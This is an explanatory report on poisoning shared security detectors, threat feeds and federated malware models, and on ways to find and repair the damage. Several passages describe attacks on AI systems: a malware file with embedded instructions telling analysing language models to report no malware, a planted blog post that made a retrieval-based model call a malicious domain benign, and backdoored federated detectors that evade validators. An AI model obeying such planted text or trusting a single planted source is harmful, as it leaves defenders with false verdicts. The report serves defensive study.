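James Newsome, Brad Karp and Dawn Song showed in the same year that an attacker can defeat a signature generator without fake connections. The early copies of their worm all carry extra strings, which the generator includes in the signature. Later copies drop one of these strings, so the signature no longer matches. The next signature contains the remaining extra strings, and the worm drops another. A worm with ten extra strings could evade ten signatures in turn. A better filter for suspicious traffic would stop the fake connections in Perdisci and colleagues' attack, but it wouldn't help here because every example the generator learns from really is the worm.

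### One report that looks like four

Some feeds rely on reports or votes from their users. If a service lists an address after five complaints, an attacker with five accounts can get a harmless address listed, unless the service weights reports by trust, as CrowdSec does.

Copying can multiply a false report without further work by the attacker. Suppose one source lists an innocent mail server after a forged report, and four feeds republish that source. A subscriber that blocks any address listed by at least three feeds would block the mail server, but would miss a real attacker that only two other feeds had detected, each with its own honeypots.

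| Address | Feeds that list it | Blocked if three feeds agree | Original observations | Blocked if two original observations agree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Innocent mail server | 4 | Yes | 1 | No |
| Real attacker | 2 | No | 2 | Yes |

The subscriber can count original observations only if the feeds include the source of each entry. Li and colleagues note that this information can get lost when a service combines many sources, and one paid service in their study combined more than a hundred.

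It is unclear how much feeds copy from one another. In Li and colleagues' data, 93% of the addresses in one small password-guessing feed also appeared in a much larger one, which had listed 88% of the shared addresses first. The small feed may have copied them, or the large one may have been faster. Most feeds overlapped very little. For malware, botnets, exploits and spam, over 97% of addresses appeared in only one feed of their category. Requiring feeds to agree would therefore discard nearly all of these entries, and copies could make up a large share of what is left.

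### Invented reports

In 2021, Priyanka Ranade and colleagues trained GPT-2, an early language model, on security news, vulnerability records and technical reports. They then used it to generate fakes by continuing real texts from their first sentence. Ten security professionals, with an average of 15 years' experience, each judged 28 real texts and 28 fakes. They accepted 79% of the fakes as true and 74% of the real texts, so they couldn't tell the two apart. The professionals weren't allowed to search the internet, which would have exposed some of the fakes.

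*What if, Behind the Curtain, There Is Only an LLM?* (Pietrzak, Mączka and Niemiec, 2025) reports a similar result with a small model on a personal computer. Professionals were correct about half the time, no better than guessing. *Can LLM-Generated Misinformation Be Detected* (2025) also concluded that people can't recognize generated reports, whatever their background.

Pietrzak and colleagues also trained a detector for machine-generated reports. It was 98.5% accurate on its test set and 88.5% accurate on unseen data. If ten of every 1,000 reports were fake and the detector were 88.5% accurate on both real and fake reports, it would catch about nine fakes but also flag about 114 real reports. Because it looks for signs of machine writing rather than false claims, it could also miss false reports written by people and might flag honest reports that a company drafted with a language model.

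Language models increasingly read these reports too, and they make mistakes even without an attacker. *Large Language Models Are Unreliable for Cyber Threat Intelligence* (2025) explains that a report about one attack often mentions other groups and methods, which the models confuse with those in the attack. *Proactively Detecting Threats* (2026) tested several models on 303 indicators from threat reports, 251 of them malicious, so a model that called everything malicious would be right 83% of the time. The Gemini models recognized most of the malicious indicators but did poorly on the harmless ones. An attacker might exploit this weakness by mentioning a competitor's domain in passing in an otherwise accurate report.

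### Hiding the guilty

An attacker can get an innocent party blocked with one false entry, but hiding a guilty party is usually harder because other people can still report it.

An attacker can flood a feed with false entries to bury the true ones. *Challenges and Opportunities of Blockchain for Cyber Threat Intelligence Sharing* calls this a denial-of-intelligence attack. Suppose 50 true entries arrive each day and analysts can check 100. If an attacker adds 950 false entries and the analysts can't tell which to check first, they will reach only about five of the true ones.

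Automatic filters may not stop such a flood. In *False Alarms, Real Damage*, Shafee, Bessani and Ferreira (2025) wrote fake texts that sounded like security warnings but had nothing to do with real threats. One described a routine software upgrade in the format of a vulnerability notice. A specialized classifier accepted up to 97% of these texts as security-related, and ChatGPT-4o accepted 75%. Both checked only whether a text was about security, so they weren't designed to catch a false claim about a real vulnerability, which would be on topic.

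An attacker can also contradict a true report. *Preventing Poisoning Attacks on AI based Threat Intelligence Systems* (2018) gives the example of database software with one kind of vulnerability. The attacker reports a different kind of vulnerability, or denies that the real one exists, and defenders look in the wrong place. False entries can also discredit a whole feed. A company that loses access to Bing because of a false entry may stop using the feed for blocking, and then the feed's true entries no longer protect the company.

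Attackers may find it easiest to hide an attack before it starts. *AuthRank* (Jia, Ramesh and colleagues, 2025) tested a language model that searches a collection of security reports before it answers. Its hypothetical attacker sets up a domain for a future malware campaign and publishes a blog post calling it a harmless update server. The post mentions that no engine on VirusTotal flags the domain, which is likely to be true of any new domain, and tells readers to suppress alerts. When asked about the domain, the model labelled it benign. A single post was enough because nobody else had written about the domain yet.

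### Checking entries before they take effect

A list of known-good infrastructure prevents the most disruptive mistakes. Li and colleagues built one from the 12,009 websites that stayed among the 25,000 most popular throughout their study. Those sites had 42,436 addresses in total. Such a list would have kept Bing off the feeds, but it would not have protected a small company. If the list also includes content delivery networks, it protects attackers who rent space on them.

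Expiry dates limit how long a false entry does harm. Feeds in the study commonly kept addresses for 30 days, though one kept them for 90. Some restarted the expiry period whenever they saw an address again, so one forged packet a month could keep a victim's address listed indefinitely. The hash feeds never removed anything, on the reasoning that a malicious file stays malicious, which is sensible for correct entries but also makes false ones permanent. At least one hash feed listed known harmless software, although such files made up less than 1% of every feed.

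Corroboration is more convincing when it comes from a different kind of sensor. Li and colleagues compared feeds of scanning machines with a network telescope, a block of more than 16 million mostly unused addresses that records whatever traffic arrives. The telescope had recorded traffic from 85% of the addresses in those feeds. But a passive telescope also records forged source addresses, so an attacker who sends forged packets across the internet could get a false address recorded by both the telescope and a honeypot that logs addresses without completing a connection. At least one of the sensors should therefore have completed a connection with the suspect address.

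Corroboration can also take too long. *A different cup of TI?* compared two leading paid services on 22 groups of attackers that both claimed to track. On average, only 2.5% to 4.0% of their indicators overlapped, and the shared ones reached the second service about a month after the first, so an address that expires after 30 days might be gone before anyone confirms it. A reasonable compromise is to let a single-source entry raise an alert but require independent evidence before blocking anything automatically.

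A lack of corroboration doesn't prove that an entry is false. In a sample from the largest hash feed, from Facebook's sharing platform, antivirus engines on VirusTotal flagged only 12% of the files. They had scanned another 50% without flagging them, and the rest weren't on the service. Li and colleagues suggest that many of these files were threats aimed specifically at Facebook, such as malicious browser extensions.

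A subscriber can also score the sources. Jia and colleagues adapted PageRank, the method Google used to rank web pages by the links pointing to them. The authority of document *d* in a collection of *n* documents is

a(d) = 0.15 / n + 0.85 · Σ s_j · a(j)

where the sum covers each document *j* that links to *d*, and *s_j* is the share of *j*'s links, by weight, that goes to *d*. Few security reports cite one another, so a language model infers the links. A newer document links to an older one if it continues the same discussion. The final score, from 0 to 1, also takes into account the document's age and the author's earlier work.

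The fake blog post scored 0.05. With the scores available, the model's answer about the domain changed from "benign" to "don't know". In a separate test on general questions with planted false answers, the scores raised accuracy by about 10–15% in most cases.

But the model would probably also answer "I don't know" if an unknown researcher had published the first true warning about the domain. Jia and colleagues acknowledge this drawback but haven't measured how often it occurs. Accepting only established sources can also exclude early warnings. Shafee and colleagues cite research that found relevant Twitter posts that appeared up to 148 days before the official vulnerability database published the same flaws.

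The test also assumed that the attacker didn't know about the scores. A post with no links pointing to it has an authority of 0.15/n under the formula. If the attacker publishes ten follow-up posts that link only to the first, the first post's authority rises to 9.5 times that. Jia and colleagues suggest either requiring several authors to agree, which an attacker could get around with fake identities, or letting authority start from a small group of verified authors.

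## Has poisoning of shared detectors been observed outside the laboratory?

Someone has deliberately corrupted the data behind several commercial antivirus products, which then blocked harmless software. This is the best-documented real case, although nobody has proved who was responsible. Attackers have also tried to mislead Gmail's spam filter and to get relays of the Tor anonymity network blocklisted, but it is unclear whether these attempts changed any detector. None of these cases involved a federated detector, and there is no good evidence that a detector learned to ignore malware in any of them.

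| Case | Was it deliberate? | Did a detector change? |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless files that vendors flagged after Kaspersky Lab did, 2010 | Yes, as an experiment | Yes, several vendors' products flagged the files |
| Ordinary software with malicious code added, about 2009–2013 | Yes, according to several vendors, but the culprit is unknown | Yes, products flagged or quarantined the genuine software |
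| Spam reported to Gmail as legitimate, 2017–2018 | Yes, according to Google | Unknown |
| Altered ransomware on VirusTotal, 2020 | Unknown | Claimed, but without published evidence |
| Forged traffic from Tor relays, 2024 | Yes, but the aim is an inference | Unknown, though some hosting companies blocked or suspended relays |

### Verdicts that spread by copying

Some of the clearest evidence comes from antivirus vendors that tested whether competitors copied their verdicts. In one test, a German computer magazine created a harmless file, asked Kaspersky Lab to add a false detection for it, and uploaded it to VirusTotal. Some months later, more than 20 scanners on the service flagged the file, according to Kaspersky analyst Kalkuhl (2010).

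Kaspersky Lab also ran a larger test of its own, described in *Kaspersky, Virus Total and unacceptable shortcuts* (2010), a post on WeLiveSecurity, the blog of its competitor ESET. Kaspersky Lab created 20 harmless programs, added false detections for ten of them, and uploaded the files to VirusTotal. Within a week and a half, up to 14 other vendors had flagged some or all of the ten. Several flagged only one or two, so the result doesn't mean that 14 companies copied all of Kaspersky Lab's detections.

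Even so, one false report had a large effect. A file could collect 15 flags, including Kaspersky Lab's own. A dataset builder who counts how many engines flag a file would have labelled it malicious at any threshold up to 15, although most of the flags probably came from a single source. A dishonest employee of a respected vendor, or an intruder who could add detections to its engine, could have used the same method against real software.

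Dr.Web, another Russian antivirus company, reported a similar test. Its chief executive, Boris Sharov, told KrebsOnSecurity (2015) that the company had sent a testing laboratory some slightly modified clean files and explained that they were harmless. Seven antivirus products flagged them. A week later, about half of the products did, although Dr.Web itself had never flagged the files. This is weaker evidence of copying, because the first seven products made their own mistakes and others could have made the same mistake independently. It also rests on Sharov's memory of a test from more than three years earlier. (KrebsOnSecurity credits Kaspersky Lab's ten files to the German magazine, apparently merging the two tests.)

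Vendors had a commercial reason to copy one another's detections. Testing laboratories compared products on as many as hundreds of thousands of files, too many to examine individually. Kaspersky Lab explained on its research site, Securelist, that testers therefore classified many files by their source and by how many engines flagged them. A vendor that correctly ignored a harmless file could look worse than competitors that had copied a false detection.

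The testing laboratory AV-Comparatives reported in *File Detection Test August 2010* (2010) that some vendors' data on widespread malware seemed to be "poisoned" with many clean files, which it removed from its test sets. The laboratory didn't establish whether anyone had put them there on purpose.

### Genuine software that looked infected

The strongest evidence of a real attack comes from companies whose products flagged legitimate software between about 2009 and 2013. In March 2013, many Microsoft customers complained that the company's antivirus program had quarantined printer code. Dennis Batchelder, who directed Microsoft's antimalware research, told Reuters that he needed about six hours to discover that someone had inserted malicious code into a copy of the legitimate file. Microsoft had classified the altered copy as malicious, and its antivirus program also quarantined the genuine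 file because the two looked so similar.

Over the following months, Batchelder's team found hundreds and then thousands of good files that someone had altered in this way. Other vendors gave similar accounts:

- Avast found a wide range of altered network drivers, including copies for different language versions.
- AVG received waves of bad samples about four times a year for four years, the last of them in early 2013.
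- Kaspersky Lab's products flagged the Steam game client, the Mail.ru game centre and the QQ messaging client in November 2012. The Register (2015) quotes the company's conclusion that an unknown third party had carried out a coordinated attack.

Four competitors described much the same attack, and two of them named the legitimate software that their products had wrongly flagged. Ordinary malware infections wouldn't explain a collection of drivers duplicated for several languages, so someone had a reason to make these files. Whoever made them used this idea more than a decade before Lan and colleagues tested it on VirusTotal.

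It is less clear whether the attackers poisoned a machine-learning model. Batchelder's description fits a learned classifier as well as an automatically generated signature that matched both files. In either case, the detector changed because its maker trusted corrupted examples.

The harm is hard to estimate. Security executives told Reuters that antivirus products raise false alarms for many reasons and that companies often catch the mistakes after only a few customers are affected. They also said the problem had become much smaller by 2015, partly because vendors had grown less willing to accept a competitor's verdict without checking it. AVG's former chief technology officer said the waves stopped after the company added special filters and improved its detection engine. Those changes may have ended the waves, but the attackers could also have stopped for other reasons.

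### The allegation against Kaspersky Lab

In August 2015, Reuters reported that two former employees had accused Kaspersky Lab of tricking competitors into flagging harmless files as malicious for more than ten years, mostly between 2009 and 2013. They said its researchers spent weeks or months at a time reverse-engineering competing products, then anonymously sent altered files to VirusTotal. They also said that Eugene Kaspersky, the company's co-founder, ordered some of the attacks, partly to punish smaller companies that he thought were copying its technology.

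They also said that Microsoft was a target because many smaller vendors followed its verdicts. An attacker who fooled Microsoft could rely on those vendors to copy the false detection and would not have to study each of their products.

Kaspersky Lab denied ever running a secret campaign to cause false alarms at competitors. Eugene Kaspersky (2015), in *The abracadabra of anonymous sources*, called the allegations false and mocked the reliance on unnamed sources. Kaspersky Lab (2015) said it had been among the victims in 2012. It also said that leading vendors had met privately at a conference in Berlin in October 2013 to discuss the attacks and possible motives, but that it was still unclear who was behind them.

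The public evidence doesn't settle the matter. The former employees wanted to remain anonymous and declined to describe any specific attack in detail, and Reuters had no evidence linking Kaspersky Lab to the printer incident. The company's open experiment in 2010 shows that it knew how false verdicts spread, but everyone who had heard about the experiment knew this too. Its claim to have been a victim doesn't rule out its involvement, since a company could both suffer such attacks and carry them out.

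Avast's chief operating officer thought the attackers were skilled malware writers having fun at the industry's expense. Sharov, although he runs a competing company, doubted that Kaspersky Lab had deliberately attacked others, and he questioned the timing of the anonymous claims, which came during a period of tension between Russia and the United States. Batchelder told his staff not to look for the culprit because he thought fixing the vulnerability was more important. That was sensible, but it meant that one of the victims best placed to identify the attacker never tried to.

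### Ransomware variants on VirusTotal

The closest case to a recorded poisoning of malware-training data is "VirusTotal Poisoning", but the evidence for poisoning is much weaker than the title suggests. The case is an entry in *ATLAS* (2020), a catalogue of attacks on AI systems that the US research organization MITRE still updates. McAfee, an antivirus company, had noticed unusually many reports of one ransomware family. It found that someone had submitted many samples of the family to a file-sharing platform within a short time. The samples shared a compile time, and their code was between 74% and 98% similar. McAfee concluded that someone had made them from one original, using a tool that automatically rewrites a program's code. Some of the variants couldn't run, but they still received the family's label.

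MITRE classifies this as an incident and lists the actor as unknown. The entry has no references and does not establish what the person wanted or whether any model changed.

*added VirusTotal case-study* (keithmanville, 2020), an earlier text added to the catalogue's predecessor in December 2020, makes stronger claims. It states that several vendors began to classify the files as ransomware and that the samples poisoned the data used to train models, but it gives no measurements to support this. MITRE's *added VirusTotal case-study*, another version of the text, lists its source as "None". AVID's *VirusTotal Poisoning* (2023), an entry in a separate vulnerability database, repeats MITRE's description almost word for word, so it adds no independent evidence.

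Poisoning is only one possible motive. A malware author might have uploaded the variants to see which ones escaped detection, and a student or researcher might have been testing the tool. An attacker who wanted a detector to ignore the family would have had little reason to submit many files that engines correctly linked to that family.

But a flood of near-identical samples can damage a model even if nobody intends it to. *Machine Learning Security in Industry* (Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues, 2022) reports one practitioner's account of a malware family that had become so common in the training data that the new model performed worse than the previous one, which affected the deployment. The practitioner blamed a poorly configured filter rather than an attack. An attacker could presumably cause the same problem on purpose, so the effect claimed in the catalogue's early text is plausible,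 though unproven in the VirusTotal case.

### Spam that users reported as legitimate

Attacks on Gmail's spam filter are the clearest documented attempts to make a shared detector accept malicious content. Users help label the filter's training data when they mark messages as spam or not spam. Elie Bursztein of Google wrote in *Attacks against machine learning* (2018) that some of the most advanced spammer groups regularly reported huge numbers of spam messages as legitimate. He counted at least four large attempts between the end of November 2017 and early 2018.

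This is label flipping on a commercial service, and its purpose is fairly clear because spammers benefit when the filter accepts their messages. Google could observe the reports themselves, which makes its account stronger than one based only on a drop in performance. However, Bursztein didn't publish the number of false reports, their share of the training data, or any change in the filter's accuracy. He also described several defences in the same article, so the attempts may have had little or no effect.

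On Securelist, Kaspersky Lab has described an anti-spam model trained on message headers collected from its users. The labels come from the company's own anti-spam engine rather than directly from user reports, so a spammer can't change them just by reporting messages and would have to fool the engine. However, the model may inherit the engine's mistakes.

### Forged scans from Tor relays

In October 2024, someone sent connection requests with Tor relays' addresses forged as the source, making the relays look as if they were attacking other machines. The Tor Project's account, *Defending the Tor network* (gus, 2024), focuses on relays that only pass traffic to other relays and so have no reason to scan the wider internet. From 20 October, hosting companies received automated complaints about port scans that appeared to come from these relays.

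Osservatorio Nessuno's *Censorship attack against the Tor network* (2024) adds that the attacker aimed the traffic at honeypots and at networks whose intrusion detectors send complaints, sometimes automatically. It describes the traffic as attempts to guess passwords for remote logins. The Tor Project's description is probably more accurate, because guessing passwords requires a full connection. But a detector that counts connection requests to the login port could easily have misclassified the traffic as password guessing.

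The forgery is well documented. Relay operators found that most of the accused relays weren't sending such traffic, and investigators working with the security company GreyNoise identified the origin of the forged packets and shut it down on 7 November. The motive is less certain, but the Tor Project wrote that the attacker "seems" to have wanted the relays' addresses on blocklists.

The effect was limited. A few relays went offline temporarily, and some operators had to ask hosting companies to restore their accounts or unblock the servers that keep the list of relays. Tor users noticed nothing. Neither account names a threat feed that added the relays, so the incident is good evidence that attackers use forged traffic against automated security systems, but not that they poisoned a feed. The Tor Project noted that much of the reporting came from a single organization, which would have made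 the complaints look better corroborated than they were.

### Cases since 2025

Some newer incidents resemble poisoning but work differently. In June 2025, the security company Check Point found a malware sample on VirusTotal that contained instructions for any language model analysing the file to report that it had found no malware. The instructions failed on the models Check Point tested. Even if they had worked, they would have affected only the analysis of that file, because they wouldn't have changed what any model had learned.

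Trend Micro, another security company, says that a case it submitted to ATLAS is based on a real data-poisoning attack on an AI model in a cloud container. This is a vendor's short description of its own finding, and the model was not a detector with many contributors. The case may show that attackers have begun to alter training data on compromised servers, but it is little evidence of how risky it is to pool security data.

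### What silence about federated detectors means

None of the incidents above involved a federated detector. Neither did any of the first ten case studies in MITRE's ATLAS catalogue, or any of thirteen that were added between December 2025 and March 2026, all of which concern language models or the tools connected to them. These case studies are only part of one catalogue, which depends on what companies choose to report, so they don't rule out that a federation has already had a malicious member.

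One reason for the lack of reports may be that there are few federations to attack. The number of organizations that train a detector together in production is hard to estimate. But nearly all the experiments described so far used simulated sites, and researchers with access to a working federation of companies would probably have used its data, or at least described it.

Poor records would also hide an attack. In the 2020 text on VirusTotal, keithmanville wrote that production machine learning systems have "little to no logging and alerting" attached to their use. In a federation, ordinary logs would not be enough to show that one site planted a backdoor. Investigators would also need that site's old updates, which the coordinator may have deleted or, with secure aggregation, never been able to read individually.

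A company that finds a malicious update may not have to tell anyone. Rules on reporting security incidents tend to focus on stolen personal data and disrupted services, and a rejected update causes neither. Disclosing the incident could also embarrass the member responsible and make other companies reluctant to join.

The most important reason is that a successful backdoor looks like an ordinary missed detection, and every detector misses some malware. Analysts who find a missed file usually add a detection for it without asking whether a partner organization trained the model to ignore it. A false alarm on popular software, by contrast, may draw complaints from thousands of customers. This difference in visibility helps explain why the best-documented attacks made harmless software look malicious, although such attacks may also be more common.

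If there were 20 federations of ten organizations each, and each organization had the 2% risk assumed earlier, about four of the federations would contain an attacker. The next table gives the chance that no case would be published, depending on how often someone notices an attack and makes it public.

| Share of attacked federations whose case becomes public | Chance of no published case |
|---|---|
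| 10% | 69% |
| 50% | 15% |
| 90% | 3% |

The absence of published cases is some evidence against frequent, destructive attacks on federations, but almost no evidence about careful backdoors. How strong the evidence is depends on the share of attacks that become public. If nine out of ten did, the lack of published cases would be strong evidence that attacks are rarer than assumed. If only one in ten did, there would most likely be no published cases even if about four federations were under attack. The true share is unknown, but it is probably much lower for backdoors than for untargeted attacks.

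There is also good reason to think attacks on federations really are rare, because a criminal who wants to get malware past a detector usually has easier options. Bursztein describes underground services that test malicious files against all the common antivirus products, and others that disguise files until they escape detection, with a warranty. Buying such a service takes much less effort than breaking into a member of a federation and influencing many rounds of training. Poisoning would make more sense for an attacker who wants to reuse the same malware against many members for a long time, or who already controls one of them.

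### What practitioners report

Anonymous surveys can reveal incidents that companies noticed but didn't publish. Grosse and colleagues surveyed 139 people who work with machine learning, 15 of them at organizations in IT security. About 17% said someone had circumvented one of their AI-based systems. When asked for details, most of them described incidents that weren't attacks on machine learning, such as data breaches, or gave too little information to classify. Only five replies clearly described attacks on machine learning, and two of those attacks were poisoning.

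One of the two replies was vague and mentioned only systems that someone had retrained to give false outputs. The other described a partner company's employees who labelled training data and felt threatened by automation. Some of them delayed or sabotaged the work, which harmed the models. This reply doesn't mention a security detector, but it describes the basic problem of a shared one, since the damage came from contributors with legitimate access and a private motive.

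Two cases among 139 participants would be a rate of 1.4%, but this rate can't be generalized to the industry. The researchers recruited participants through their own contacts and online communities, and people who had experienced an attack may have been more or less willing to answer than others. Fewer than a third said they knew much about attacks on machine learning, so some could have experienced poisoning without recognizing it. *Comparative Insights on Adversarial Machine Learning from Industry and Academia* (2026) is more recent, but its participant pool was also too small to generalize to the whole industry, as its researchers acknowledge.

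Practitioners worry about poisoning even though there are few reports of it. In earlier interviews with 28 organizations, cited by Grosse and colleagues, poisoning was the attack on machine learning that caused the most concern. According to *Challenges in Deploying Machine Learning* (2020), the practitioners interviewed weren't equipped to detect such attacks or respond to them. But when Grosse and colleagues asked an open question about the most pressing security challenges, only seven answers named poisoning, while 35 named conventional security problems such as access control.

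Participants who considered poisoning irrelevant most often said that outsiders had no access to their training data, and others said that their own staff curated it. Among those who considered it relevant, one said that sharing data among many users made the threat credible. Both views are reasonable for the systems concerned, but an organization that joins a shared detector gives up the control over training data that the first group relies on.

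## How can a poisoned detector be found and repaired?

A backdoored detector usually passes an ordinary accuracy test. *CrowdGuard* (Rieger, Krauß and colleagues, 2024) reports an image classifier that was 62.0% accurate without an attack and 61.5% with a backdoor that worked 80% of the time. To find such a backdoor, a federation has to test the detector on one kind of malware at a time, or examine what each participant sent during training. How well the federation can repair the damage depends largely on what the coordinator stored before anyone suspected an attack.

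### Testing each family against the previous release

*FLShield* (Kabir, Song and colleagues, 2023) measured how much an overall figure can hide. In its experiments, 40% of the clients relabelled one class as another, and the coordinator used plain averaging.

| Data | Overall accuracy, attackers removed | Overall accuracy, attacked | Recall on the attacked class, attackers removed | Recall on the attacked class, attacked |
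|---|---|---|---|---|
| Photographs (CIFAR-10) | 78.8% | 76.2% | 83.6% | 50.7% |
| Handwritten characters | 99.4% | 96.0% | 99.3% | 64.4% |
| Pictures of clothing | 87.8% | 82.9% | 82.0% | 36.9% |
| Loan records | 95.4% | 76.9% | 95.9% | 47.6% |

On the photographs, recall on the attacked class fell by 33 percentage points, while overall accuracy fell by less than three.

A federation can therefore keep some samples of each family out of training and run both the old and the new detector on them before every release. It doesn't need many samples to notice a large loss. Suppose the old detector catches 95% of a family and the new one only 60%. If a detector misses each sample with probability *q*, the chance of at least *k* misses among *n* samples is

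P = Σ C(n, j) · q^j · (1 − q)^(n − j), summed from j = k to n

where C(n, j) is the number of ways to choose *j* samples from *n*. The next table uses *q* = 0.05 for a healthy detector and *q* = 0.40 for the poisoned one.

| Samples of the family | Investigate at | Chance of a false alarm | Chance of noticing the fall to 60% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3 misses | 1.2% | 83% |
| 20 | 5 misses | 0.3% | 95% |
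| 30 | 7 misses | 0.06% | 98% |

Twenty samples per family are enough for most purposes. A federation that tests 100 families would then get a false alarm in about one release in four, which seems tolerable. With ten samples, it would get about one false alarm per release.

The table assumes that the old detector's recall is known exactly. If it isn't, the federation can compare the two detectors sample by sample. Suppose the old one catches 19 of 20 samples and the new one catches 12, all among those 19. The new detector then misses seven samples that the old one caught and gains none. If gains and losses were equally likely, the chance of all seven differences being losses would be 1 in 128.

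Small losses are much harder to detect. Noticing a fall from 95% to 90% with similar confidence takes nearly 500 samples, more than exist for many families. The samples also have to be reasonably varied, because twenty near-copies of one file are little better than one. Like any test on ordinary samples, this one misses backdoors that need an added trigger.

### Samples and detectors that the attacker can't see

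An attacker who knows the test samples can train the detector to keep recognizing those files and miss the rest of the malware family the attacker wants to hide. It is safer for each member to keep its own test set private and report only the results, so that a dishonest member knows only its own samples. This fails if no honest member has samples of that family, which is also when a backdoor lasts longest.

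Members can also keep a second detector trained only on their own data and run it alongside the shared one. They then look at the files that only the local detector flags, which requires no labels in advance. Most of these disagreements will be false alarms by the weaker local detector, but false alarms should involve many unrelated programs. If thirty of a month's disagreements are files that resemble one another, an analyst should examine them. The local detector can only help with malware families that already appear in its owner's data.

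### Members as validators

FLShield and CrowdGuard use members' private data during training, before the coordinator accepts an update. (RADAR's mutual testing, described earlier, is based on a similar idea.)

In FLShield, the coordinator first blends similar updates into candidate models, so that validators can't easily reconstruct anyone's training data. Each validator then calculates, for every class,

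change in class *i* = average loss of the previous global model − average loss of the candidate

on its own samples of that class. A negative number means that the candidate has become worse at recognizing the class. The coordinator discards validators' reports that look like outliers, averages the rest, and scores each candidate by its worst class. It keeps the better half of the candidates. In the tests above, this restored recall on the attacked class to at least 81% on all four datasets, and to about 97% on the loan records.

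Scoring by the worst class suits a malware detector well if the classes are families. If the only classes are "benign" and "malicious", the average would again hide a failure to detect one family. Rare families are harder to score because a validator with too few samples of a class leaves that entry blank, and the coordinator estimates it from the other entries. If only one validator has enough samples of a family, nearly all the scores for that family are estimates, and the one real measurement might look like the outlier. FLShield also discards half the candidates even when nobody is attacking.

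In CrowdGuard, each client runs every other client's model on its own data and compares the outputs of all the layers with those of the current global model. This assumes that planting a backdoor changes how some neurons behave even on ordinary inputs. The client uses statistical tests to find models that differ suspiciously, removes the smaller group, and repeats this until nothing stands out. It then votes on each model. The models stay inside protected hardware so that clients can't copy them.

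Rieger and colleagues tested CrowdGuard mainly on CIFAR-10 with 20 clients, nine of them malicious. In all but one of the listed settings, it rejected every poisoned model and no honest one. The exception was the first round of training from a random starting model. According to the paper's text, CrowdGuard accepted every model in that round, but the figures in its results table mean it rejected every one. The backdoor had no effect that early anyway. Checking 20 models took each client about 30 seconds, which is acceptable for a federation of companies.

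### When validators lie

CrowdGuard and FLShield are both designed to work even when some validators lie. CrowdGuard groups similar ballots, keeps the larger group, and adopts the most common ballot in it. In one test, the malicious clients voted to accept everything and two honest clients made a mistake. A simple majority vote let two of the nine poisoned models through, while CrowdGuard's method stopped all nine. Kabir and colleagues designed two attacks in which validators falsify their reports to FLShield. The attacks had little success, except that one reduced the detection of both malicious and honest updates by about ten percentage points under a distributed backdoor.

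These protections need an honest majority among the voters. If all ten members of a federation vote, up to four can be dishonest. If the coordinator draws a few validators at random to save work, dishonest members can form a majority by chance:

| Dishonest members out of ten | Dishonest majority among 3 validators | Dishonest majority among 5 validators |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 0% |
| 2 | 6.7% | 0% |
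| 3 | 18.3% | 8.3% |
| 4 | 33.3% | 26.2% |

These chances are for a single draw. If two members are dishonest and three new validators are drawn each round, the chance of at least one dishonest majority in fifty rounds is 97%. A small federation should therefore let everyone vote. Random draws are much safer in large populations. Rieger and colleagues calculate that drawing fewer than 50 validators from 1,000 clients is enough to make the risk negligible if the share of attackers is small.

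Even when most members are honest, a vote can approve a poisoned model if few of them have samples of the affected malware family. Suppose three of ten members have samples and one of the three is the attacker. The two honest ones see recall collapse and object, but the other seven see no change and vote with the attacker, so the model passes 8 to 2. A better rule for family tests would let a single member stop a release by showing the others the samples that the detector now misses. A member could abuse this rule to delay releases, but the others would soon find out because they can run the same files.

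### Updates that don't fit a client's history

The coordinator can also look for clients whose updates are inconsistent over time, which is the approach of *FLDetector* (2022). An honest client's data stay roughly the same from one round to the next, so its next update should be predictable:

predicted update = last update + H · (current global model − previous global model)

Here the update is the gradient, and *H* describes how quickly the gradient changes as the model's parameters change. If a client last sent 0.50, the parameter has since moved from 1.0 to 1.2, and *H* is 0.5, the coordinator predicts 0.50 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.60. It would treat 0.58 as normal, but would treat a client as suspicious if it sent −0.40 and its updates kept differing from the predictions in later rounds.

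This should work best against attackers who invent their updates. A gateway that trains correctly on Mirai traffic produces updates as consistent with its own history as an honest gateway's, so the prediction would probably fit. *Tracing Back the Malicious Clients in Poisoning Attacks to Federated Learning* (2024) found that FLDetector often failed to identify malicious clients accurately, and attributes this to differences between honest clients' data. *Toward Malicious Clients Detection in Federated Learning* (2025) reports that detection methods often flag honest clients too, especially when targeted and untargeted attacks occur together. Both papers present rival methods, so there was some incentive to find weaknesses, but the explanation about data differences is consistent with what happens to Krum and the median on dissimilar data.

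Detecting a malicious client from its past updates is also slow. *FedRecover* (Cao, Jia and colleagues, 2022) points out that a coordinator needs many updates before it can be confident, and by then the client has often already poisoned the model.

### Scanning the finished model

A member that receives a finished detector can scan it for backdoors without knowing how it was trained. Some scanners search for a small pattern that makes many malicious inputs look benign, but they can't find such a pattern if the backdoor responds to a malware family's own traits. Others compare the model's parameters or internal outputs with those of clean models. These scanners detected a broad malware backdoor fairly well in the experiments described earlier, which is why Jigsaw Puzzle limited its backdoor to one family.

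Published detection rates for such tools are unreliable guides to how well they will work in practice. *SoK* (Abad, Krček and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 183 papers on backdoor defences from leading security and AI conferences. Nearly 60% of the defences work on a model after training. Over 73% of the defences were tested on MNIST or CIFAR-10, two collections of small images, and only about a fifth on the harder ImageNet-1K. Researchers almost never tested a defence against an attacker who knew about it, and rarely against poisoned examples with correct labels, the kind that an outsider can most easily get into a malware dataset. In over 3,000 experiments by Abad and colleagues, results varied substantially with the setup, and some defences did much worse than originally reported.

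CrowdGuard's perfect scores come from these same two image datasets. Rieger and colleagues tested the method against attackers who adapted to it, which most papers don't do, but a 100% rate on CIFAR-10 is weak evidence of how well it would work on 400 malware families.

Abad and colleagues also found that papers report too little about how defences behave when there is no attack. This matters a great deal if attacks are rare. Suppose 20 of 1,000 releases are poisoned, and a scanner catches 95% of poisoned detectors but also flags 5% of clean ones. It would flag 19 poisoned releases and 49 clean ones, so only 28% of its alarms would be real. A federation should therefore respond to an alarm by running more tests, not by discarding the detector.

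### Tracing the culprit

Stored updates can reveal an attacker whom no single round exposed. Suppose one parameter decides whether the detector misses a certain file. Nine honest sites send small random changes between −0.02 and 0.02, and the attacker sends 0.02 every time. After fifty rounds, a typical honest site's changes add up to about 0.1 in either direction, while the attacker's add up to 1.0. In a real model, the coordinator would calculate how much each stored update pushed the model towards missing the file.

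*Tracing Back the Malicious Clients in Poisoning Attacks to Federated Learning* presents a method of this kind, FLForensics, which starts from an input that the model got wrong and works back through saved checkpoints to identify the malicious clients. The paper reports perfect or nearly perfect accuracy in all its experiments. However, a version that used only the misclassified input wrongly flagged at least eight honest clients as malicious on CIFAR-10, because some honest clients also push the model towards the wrong answer.

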